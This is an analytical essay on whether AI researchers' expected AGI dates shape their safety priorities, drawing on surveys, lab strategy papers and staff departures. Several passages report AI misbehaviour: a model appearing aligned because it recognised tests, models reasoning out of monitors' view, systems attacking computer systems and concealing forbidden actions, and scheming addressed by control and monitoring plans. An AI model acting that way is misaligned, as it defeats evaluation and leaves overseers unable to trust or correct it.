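Something other than timelines seems to have raised support for safety work after 2016, plausibly worry about systems already in use. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked which issues companies and governments should manage carefully over the next ten years. The five that researchers rated highest were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. A researcher could want more work on all of these without expecting HLMI this century.

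Researchers also did not become more worried about catastrophe as they came to expect HLMI sooner. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Answers to two questions directly about extinction or permanent loss of human power barely changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2023 results, reports that the average answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on one question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the other. The fall on the first measure may therefore be due to its wording, but none of the three measures shows the clear increase we would expect if nearer dates made researchers more worried.

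### What the safety question measures

The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked how much society should prioritise safety research, not what respondents would do themselves. The 2019 survey suggests that more researchers want safety to have a higher priority than have worked on it. It found that 68% of respondents wanted a higher priority for safety, while 15% chose the top level of familiarity with the subject, which the survey described as having worked on it.

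Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour when they asked about military work. They found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. Saying they would resign is still only a stated intention, but acting on it would put their own jobs at risk. A similar question about safety might ask whether respondents would give up a project, a promotion or a year of their career for it.

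The question also measures opinion relative to safety's current priority, which changes over time. Governments and companies gave AI risk much more attention in 2023 than in 2022. Researchers who answered "more" in both years may therefore have wanted a higher absolute level of effort in 2023, even though the share giving that answer was similar (68% and 70%).

Its definition of safety research is also broad. The examples included making AI systems easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, mathematically verifying that systems behave as specified, and working out policies that spread the benefits of AI. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an additional example about measuring and reducing bias, which made no detectable difference to their answers. The expected date of HLMI matters a great deal for some of this work and hardly at all for the rest, so a combined answer is weak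 evidence of which kinds of safety work researchers favour.

Timelines ought to affect how valuable researchers think it is to work on safety now, and a narrower set of questions in the 2016 survey comes closer to measuring that judgement. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would do exactly what people asked for, which may differ from what they want. Most respondents (70%) said this pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought the problem less valuable to work on now than others in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable.

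Someone who thinks HLMI is 45 years away can consistently consider a safety problem important but think it is too early to work on it. The belief that it is too early should weaken as the expected date gets closer. The share of respondents choosing one of the top two ratings of importance did rise, from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023, and Grace and colleagues report that respondents also came to see the problem as more urgent. But in both 2022 and 2023, respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, even though the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer between those surveys.

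### Comparing researchers within a survey

Averages can't show whether the researchers who expect AI sooner are the ones who want more safety work. Support for safety work might have risen mostly among researchers who expect AI later, for instance. Finding out requires comparing individual researchers' answers within the same survey.

The 2023 survey data could be used to test for a link between timelines and safety priorities, because Grace and colleagues published the anonymised answers. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and 1,329 answered the safety question. If the survey software assigned the two questions independently, about 820 people answered both, which would usually be enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.1.

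Field asked more directly about timing, but of a much smaller sample: 111 people, mostly academics, with some engineers and about ten safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average ratings for four statements.

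| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were much less likely than academics or people in industry to dismiss AGI as too distant, and much less likely to think that people exaggerate its risks. But most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the study, so they may not resemble safety researchers elsewhere. The same pattern didn't hold between the other two groups, as people in industry were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too distant but slightly more inclined to call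 the risks overstated. Fewer than 20 people were from industry, so neither difference is strong evidence.

The statement about distance also combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks preparation will take 40 years would disagree with it, and so would one who expects AGI in 2028. According to Field, agreement with the statement is highly correlated with other beliefs in the survey, but some of that correlation is expected because the statement already includes the words "worth worrying about".

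Field found that respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and tends to consider the risks overstated. The other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group also tended to prefer what Field calls shorter timelines, but the term refers to when respondents thought people *should* build AGI, not when they expected it.

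Overall, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both, since the two figures add up to 119%. Those respondents may have been thinking of disasters that less capable systems could cause.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of very advanced AI arriving within a few years. Another was a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, and the texts differed in much more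 than the dates they implied. The experiment therefore can't show whether a nearer date changes researchers' minds. Psychologists have studied that question more thoroughly with members of the public.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger survey, which surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also significantly more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

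One explanation is that those who believe AGI is coming include both people who look forward to it and people who fear it, since either attitude makes more sense if AGI is really going to happen. Some people might hold both attitudes, for example if they fear AGI but want it developed quickly so that their own side gets there first. The published percentages don't show how many do.

Whether researchers think AGI is inevitable is also a poor measure of when they expect it. One researcher could be certain that AGI will come but expect it in 2150, while another could give it a 60% chance by 2035 without calling it inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as a concern, but about 95% of them named other concerns.

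The results depend heavily on how the question is asked. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about respondents' main worry, about 3% of the whole sample named existential risk. In Grace's 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A person can consistently believe that extinction has a 10% chance and that misinformation, which is already here, is the more pressing concern. O'Donovan and colleagues object to Grace's approach because it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides their uncertainty. Their open question avoids that problem, but a respondent's single greatest worry is a crude measure of how much safety work that person would support.

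### Dates and priorities among safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed its attendees before it took place, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing each one better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The median estimated probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

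People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation, so differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the data are compatible with a moderate relation or with none.

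Respondents' timelines seemed to matter more for how they would divide resources. On a scale from −2 (less) to 2 (more), respondents rated whether people working on existential risk should change the effort they put into each of several problems. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. The average across all respondents was slightly negative, at −0.14.

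This split is consistent with Taylor and MacAskill's argument that preventing a takeover deserves relatively more weight when AI comes early. It is the clearest sign in any of these surveys that respondents' timelines are related to which *kinds* of safety work they prioritize. But since the median date was 2033, at most 29 respondents expected AGI by 2032. Respondents may also have read the question differently, with some meaning that the whole field should grow and others that effort should shift between problems within a fixed budget.

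The group agreed more on other questions. Almost three-quarters (43 of 59) wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. When they could choose up to three areas for significant new investment, only 15% chose technical safety research. It ranked tenth of 14 options, behind advocacy, policy and US-China relations. The group's median date of 2033 is earlier than most AI researchers expect, so expecting AI soon does not always lead people to favour technical work.

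### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Timelines could affect who goes into AI safety without changing the opinions of anyone already in the field. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, so the people who become safety leaders will mostly be those who expect it sooner. Safety leaders' median date of 2033 is 14 years earlier than the median for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although some of that gap exists because the safety leaders were asked about an easier milestone and surveyed later. If short timelines draw people into the field, they increase the amount of safety work, but a survey of people who have already joined can't detect that effect.

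Selection can also distort correlations inside the field. Imagine 400 researchers, with 100 in each combination of early or late dates and high or low concern. Everyone joins the safety field except the 100 with late dates and low concern. In the field, half of the people with early dates are highly concerned, compared with all of the people with late dates. A survey of the field would correctly find that earlier dates go with less concern there, even though the two are unrelated among all 400 researchers. Selection like this would partly cancel a real link between early dates and high concern, so the link could be stronger than the correlation of −0.25 suggests.

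It could equally be too high. A commenter on the results complained that the meeting drew heavily on one cluster of like-minded people and represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. If most guests came from a circle that expected AI soon and rated the risk high, and a few came from a circle that expected it later and rated the risk lower, the two answers would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

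Concern about AI could also change a researcher's forecast. Someone who is frightened of AI may read more about its successes than its failures, and so expect faster progress. Someone who finds talk of catastrophe silly may settle on a late date because it gives them a respectable reason not to engage. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. They may have become worried by thinking about the subject, or thought about it because they were already worried, and a survey taken at one time can't show which.

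Researchers' beliefs about current methods might explain both their timelines and their safety priorities. The safety researchers in Field's study were more likely than the other groups to think that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. That belief supports an early date, because no unknown breakthrough would have to come first. It also makes safety experiments on today's systems look more useful. Two researchers could differ in both their dates and their priorities for this reason alone, and persuading one of them to expect AGI sooner without changing their view of the methods might not change their work.

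Expected dates also differ widely by where researchers studied. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who were undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Neither citations nor years of experience predicted the dates, so greater expertise probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap was smaller by 2023, but respondents educated in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If attitudes to safety also differ between regions, a worldwide survey could show a correlation between expected dates and safety priorities that doesn't hold within any one region.

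Shared reading and deference also make it harder to tell whether researchers' timelines affect their priorities. Before the February 2026 meeting, the organisers circulated memos by attendees, and several popular ones argued for more work on human seizures of power. The commenter who criticised the guest list suspected that the memos had influenced the result on that question. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading them, and that many would have already thought about the issue. An influential essay can change both when a reader expects advanced AI and which projects they prefer. These changes would appear together in the data even if the reader would have taken up the projects without changing their timeline.

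Researchers may not notice how far their views differ from their colleagues'. In 2023, 44% said they did not disagree much with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% said they disagreed a lot, even though forecasts varied widely. Someone who wants to defer to the field's opinion could easily rely instead on an impression of it formed from a few colleagues.

A better test would follow the same researchers over time to see whether those who come to expect AI sooner then change their views on safety or their work. The 2019 survey partly did this by contacting people who had taken part in 2016. But Zhang's team did not release individual answers because it had promised participants privacy, so outsiders can't run the comparison. Even a study like this would need to account for events, such as the release of ChatGPT, that might change both timelines and priorities.

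### How far a stated date depends on the question

All of this assumes that a researcher has a stable expected date, which the 2023 survey gives strong reason to doubt. In the combined answers, machines had a 50% chance of surpassing people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

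The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of the two questions, so differences of opinion between the groups can't plausibly explain the 69-year gap. The gap also exceeded 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people how much there is to automate.

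A subtler change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled forecast would give consistent answers to either question, but the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still real, because both surveys used both versions and combined them in the same way.

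Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive, so many were probably working out an answer on the spot. This may be the simplest reason why support for safety research did not vary with when they expected HLMI. An estimate first made for the survey is unlikely to have shaped the views on research policy that they already held.

Estimates of risk are no more stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less affected by the wording, since they know the subject and work with numbers.

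Noise of this kind makes real relations look weaker than they are. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. If the noise in the two measures is unrelated, the correlation a survey finds is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of dates × reliability of risk estimates)

Suppose half of the variation in each measure is noise, so both reliabilities are 0.5. A true correlation of −0.5 would then appear as −0.25, the figure from the survey of safety leaders. These reliabilities are hypothetical, but the survey does contain signs of noise. Some respondents said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on a computer, because they expected robots to be the bottleneck. The middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, so a different reading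 of the definition could move someone from the late group to the early one with no change in what they believed about AI.

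## How have expected dates changed what labs, safety groups and their staff do?

Since 2023, AI companies, safety groups and their employees have often mentioned short timelines when explaining changes to their projects, budgets or jobs. These forecasts seem to have pushed some of them towards work that can be ready within a few years. But in nearly every case, something else could have led to the same decision, usually disappointment with an earlier method or distrust of an employer.

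### Google DeepMind's plan for AGI by 2030

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety researchers (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) were unusually explicit in linking their strategy to a date. They weighed approaches that might one day give strong theoretical guarantees, but might not be ready in time, against rougher, more improvised ones that researchers can test now and use sooner.

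Shah and colleagues were highly uncertain about when powerful AI would arrive, but thought it could plausibly exist by 2030. They planned for AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because time might be short, they wanted an "anytime" approach that their company could put into practice quickly whenever it became necessary. They therefore concentrated on measures that fit easily into the way companies already train models, such as using AI to help people check an AI's answers, monitoring models for suspicious behaviour and limiting what a model can access.

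The date affects the kind of safety work here, though it is a plausible early date rather than a central estimate. Two of the paper's other assumptions support the same choice. Shah and colleagues expect AI's abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as companies put in more computing power and research, which would let researchers test each measure on one generation of models and correct it before the next. They also find it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, leaving very little time to react to new problems. Measures that can be introduced quickly would then be valuable even if the acceleration began in 2045. Whatever the timeline, a company that trains models also has a practical reason to prefer additions to its existing process.

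Shah and colleagues' plan leaves new dangers from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for future research. If AI progress accelerates as expected, that research might have only months. Part of their answer to this problem is that AI could take over more of the safety work.

### Three decisions about interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside an AI model. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their plans for it since early 2025. People at both companies mentioned short timelines, but they drew opposite conclusions about ambitious research.

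In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability could diagnose problems in very advanced models as reliably as a medical scan. Because such powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready, Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, aiming to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

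Amodei had two reasons to pursue a project that needed at least five years, even with a possible deadline of 2027. He thought each advance would make a good outcome more likely, even if the full scan came too late. He also thought the deadline could be pushed back. If chip export controls gave the United States a one- or two-year lead over China, American companies could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. By his own figures this might not be enough, since the project would finish in April 2030 at the earliest, more than two years after the end of 2027.

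The forecast explains why Anthropic is hurrying its interpretability research better than it explains why the company chose that field. Anthropic had made interpretability central to its work when the company was new, and Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it could succeed. He also expected it to bring a commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations of a model's decisions. His wider recommendations included faster interpretability research, disclosure rules and export controls, and he wrote that "we should do all of them anyway".

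In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work on specific problems in preparing for AGI and measure its progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. One reason they gave in their central claim was that "AGI timelines are plausibly relatively short".

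The team gave much more detail about its disappointing results. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The team predicted that detectors built from these concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The technique also did poorly at making models forget dangerous knowledge. The researchers still found it useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in it.

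A simpler method had meanwhile helped Anthropic test its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers identified and subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this case, which he said had influenced him.

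Nanda's hopes for full reverse-engineering had faded before the announcement. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he described interpretability as one useful tool among many. His view had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". A researcher who changed their mind this way would have good reason to change projects even if they expected AGI in 2045.

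The timeline still matters to Nanda and colleagues' argument in one respect. They think that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models, which makes experiments on current models more useful. But they consider studying the most advanced models available a fairly robust strategy even if AI later changes.

Some readers objected to planning on such a short horizon. One thought that asking for work to be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team conceded that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and its members disagree about how many. But the team thinks too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and it recommends checking after about two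 weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism. It accepts that slow basic research is hard to justify when timelines are short, but argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result, and that the pragmatic approach does neither properly. Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, considered the failure of the ambitious approach foreseeable. This judgment came from doubt that the methods would work and didn't depend on a forecast.

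Anthropic's interpretability team later moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the past year the team had shifted from trying to explain models fully to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern models that already exist, although the 18-month limit might suggest a short timeline.

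One influence on safety priorities is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring only what they write may miss more. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Priorities also depended on which methods worked. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to reach, while methods that translate internal activity into readable text were working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them.

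These reasons would all justify the change even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Rapid progress caused the problems, but a team does not need a forecast to respond to problems it has already seen. Lindsey's team also does not consider its tools reliable enough to be the main defence, so Anthropic seems unlikely to reach Amodei's goal by the start of 2027, though "by 2027" could mean by the end of that year.

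Other safety deadlines at Anthropic have no evident link to an AI timeline. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a February 2026 goal to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. It had explained that it might soon face more sophisticated attackers and that it had a technical plan it believed should work. Managers often set such deadlines by estimating how long a job will take, so a nearby date on a safety plan is weak evidence that a company expects AGI by then.

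### OpenAI's four-year goal and MIRI's change of direction

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its post *Introducing Superalignment* included a forecast that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. The company created a team for the work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use many copies of it to do the rest of the work.

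On paper, the forecast increased the amount of safety work and influenced what kind was done. Yet OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the plan, after both its leaders resigned. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He left unhappy, so his account may be one-sided. But OpenAI had not announced that superintelligence was further away, so a later forecast is unlikely to explain why the team was dissolved. An early expected date can help start a safety programme but fail to protect it when other teams want the same resources.

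For most of its history, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, studied the mathematical theory of how to make a very capable AI pursue the right goals. In 2020 it reported that a research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It has since tried to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

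"Fast enough" depends on both how soon AI will arrive and how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks the theory needs another fifty years would make the same choice whether they expected superintelligence in 2030 or 2050. A commenter on Nanda's post wrote that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and several others no longer believed that fundamental scientific progress on the problem was plausible. The commenter disagreed with them about the difficulty, still thought such progress was plausible, and wanted more people to attempt it. MIRI also had a new opportunity because politicians and the public had become far more willing to discuss extinction after the release of ChatGPT.

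### Hobbhahn's attempt to derive a plan from a date

Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), he worked backward from a plausible scenario in which AI could replace the top researchers at an AI company by 2027, and asked what safety work would have to achieve by then.

He settled on two minimum aims for companies. They would have to stop outsiders from stealing their most capable models, and make sure that the first AI to substantially speed up alignment research was not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate). To be cautious, he assumed that safety research would make no major breakthroughs in the meantime.

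This gave him an order of priorities. He put first the measures he thought companies could not do without:

- keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to how they reach their answers
- better monitoring of what models write and do
- control methods that would limit the damage from a model that was scheming
- a deeper understanding of scheming, along with better tests and stronger security

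Interpretability and other longer-term research came second. He wanted people to continue with them, but a plan for 2027 couldn't count on their success.

Hobbhahn's list depends on both the expected date and the assumption that breakthroughs won't come in time. Amodei, who was considering the same years, was more hopeful about interpretability. Hobbhahn's field may also have influenced his list, since his organisation already specialised in studying scheming.

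Hobbhahn's first priority has become harder to achieve because, by December 2026, models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for inspecting their internal activity directly. A plan made for a short timeline can become outdated before that timeline ends. Hobbhahn partly allowed for this, because he also wanted control methods that would work without readable reasoning.

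### Employees who left and employees who stayed

Someone who leaves an AI company with a warning may have come to think catastrophe more likely, or have lost trust in their employer, without expecting advanced AI any sooner.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is unusually clear because he has published his forecasts for years. By the end of 2022, while he was working at OpenAI, his median forecast for AGI was already 2027, and he stayed until April 2024. He has written that he quit because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Since his median had been early for more than a year, a loss of trust explains the timing of his departure better than a change of forecast. His forecast probably still mattered, because the conduct of OpenAI's current leaders would have given him less reason to leave if he had expected AGI in 2060.

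Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI in November after four years of safety work there. He said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", and that when he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would survive that long. He didn't name a year. He argued that no company had a solution to alignment, that the faster companies raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time, and that even a responsible company might have to speed up if its rivals cut corners. Someone who expected AGI in 2045 could accept this argument if they thought a solution would take until 2055.

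Jacob Coxon, who helped train new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon accepted that the companies' safety work was real, but thought it inadequate given the pressure they were under. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own to develop such a technology, an objection that would be just as strong if superintelligence were thirty years away.

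Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he believed the company was trying its best, and he did not resign.

Hubinger's figure is sometimes read as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but it combines two judgements. In simplified form:

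chance of extinction by 2036 = chance that dangerous enough AI exists by 2036 × chance that it then kills everyone by 2036

People with very different timelines can arrive at the same 10% risk. One person might be certain that such AI will exist by then and give it a 10% chance of killing everyone. Another might give it a 20% chance of existing by then and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low and worried that AI might soon improve itself. His concern therefore depends on future progress, but his figure doesn't show when he expects that progress.

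These departures also affected safety work in different ways. Coxon had worked on making models more capable and said he was leaving the industry, so his resignation reduced the effort going into building AI but did not add to safety work. OpenAI lost safety expertise when Kokotajlo and Adler left. Kokotajlo then published forecasts and scenarios, so leaving changed the kind of work he did more than the amount.

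### Why similar dates lead to different choices

Everyone in the table considered very advanced AI plausible by about 2027, though their definitions of it varied. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked at OpenAI until the same month as Kokotajlo.

| Person | Forecast | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance of AGI by about 2027 (February 2024) | Left OpenAI and published warnings |
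| Aschenbrenner | AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (June 2024) | Urged the United States to build faster than China and started an investment fund |
| Hobbhahn | AI able to replace top AI researchers plausible by 2027 (January 2025) | Drew up safety priorities for companies |
| Amodei | Very powerful AI possible in 2026 or 2027 (April 2025) | Kept building it and put more into interpretability |

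People who expect the same date respond differently partly because they want to prevent different outcomes. Amodei thinks nobody can stop AI progress but that people can steer it, and he wants democracies to have powerful AI before autocracies do. Aschenbrenner similarly fears losing to China. For both, an earlier date makes it more urgent to stay ahead. Someone who mainly fears that any developer will lose control of its AI would see the same date as a reason to slow everyone down.

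People also disagree about whether stopping would achieve anything. According to Coxon, researchers at these companies see the dangers but keep working because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. On that view, a cautious researcher who leaves hardly delays AI and may make the company less careful. The argument is weaker if many people would leave together, or if their leaving would help bring about regulation.

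The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that the companies are as trapped as they believe. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he attributes the present danger to a narrow type of system: AI agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and run for days unsupervised. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of expected revenue. He may underestimate the loss, because companies also want agents that can work alone for days on ordinary software. If he is right, though, an employee could stay and press for that change without asking the company to give up its position.

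Whether to stay at a company also depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company looks great to anyone who believes that alignment is difficult but within reach of its methods. If alignment is much harder than that, he thinks the prospects are grim for everyone. Someone who expects short timelines and holds the first view can do useful work at Anthropic, while someone who holds the second might do more good by campaigning, as MIRI decided to do.

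Trust in a company's motives can matter as much as expected dates. Hubinger once rejected a comparison between Anthropic and the company Mechanize, pointing out that Anthropic's founders had explicitly altruistic intentions, while Mechanize mostly made no such claims. He added, "I work at Anthropic, so take that as you will". His distinction depends on the founders' intentions, so it would hold whatever dates the two companies expected.

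Finally, people have different opportunities. The head of a research team may have a lot of influence inside a company, while a well-known former employee may be more useful to journalists and legislators.

### The limits of stated reasons

These cases are a biased sample. They leave out researchers who changed projects without announcing it, and those whose timelines shortened but who carried on as before. One reader thanked Nanda for explaining his team's change of direction and remarked that "most people pivot quietly". Someone whose median moves from 2030 to 2040 has little reason to post about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares in the company. Kokotajlo refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, which makes his account more credible. Colleagues who signed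 may have had different reasons for leaving, and the public heard less from them.

Insiders' descriptions of their colleagues have a similar weakness. Newport quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that human extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Marks can observe his colleagues far better than an outsider, but he was joining a public argument about Coxon's resignation, not reporting a survey. Even if he is right, senior employees might be more concerned because they know more, or because people who take the danger seriously are more likely to rise at Anthropic.

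People also explain decisions after seeing how they turned out. Nanda's team attributed its change of direction to rapid AI progress and lessons from past research, but added that the best argument was now that the new approach seemed to be working. That is a good reason to continue, but the team could not have known it when it made the change. Likewise, a researcher looking back from 2026, when short timelines are much discussed, may overstate how much a forecast influenced a decision made in 2023.

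The intended audience influences which reasons people mention. In his essay, Amodei asked researchers to take up interpretability, rival companies to invest in it and governments to restrict chip exports. The idea of a race against time supports all three requests. Fortune (2026) observed that a later essay of his, from January 2026, was as much a marketing message as a call to action, but did not suggest that he was insincere. The steps Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable, which most business customers want. A sincere belief and a commercial interest can lead to the same decision, and readers can't tell from a published explanation how much each contributed.

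Hubinger's admission that his company had no plan for superintelligence is harder to explain as salesmanship, so it is fairly good evidence of what he believes about alignment. But he didn't say what he would do if he expected superintelligence twenty years later than he does, so we can't judge how his timeline affects his choices.

Records made before a decision would be better evidence. A company could survey its staff anonymously every few months about when they expect AGI, and publish the results alongside the number of people and the share of computing power it devotes to each kind of safety work. Outsiders could then see whether resources moved after forecasts changed, and whether teams that expected AGI sooner chose different projects. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was specific enough for this kind of check, but the company never published the figures outsiders would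 have needed.

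## Why does the same forecast feel urgent to some people and not to others?

Two researchers can agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and feel very differently about it, because fear depends on more than the forecast. Psychologists have found that people tend to fear a danger more when it is close or easy to picture, even if they think it no more likely. But several well-known experiments in this field gave much weaker results when other teams repeated them, and most of the participants were students or members of the public, so AI researchers may react differently.

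In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what people should do when their feelings lag behind their beliefs. He asks whether he should already be more worried if he expects to be much more worried once he meets very advanced AI.

### How fear departs from probability

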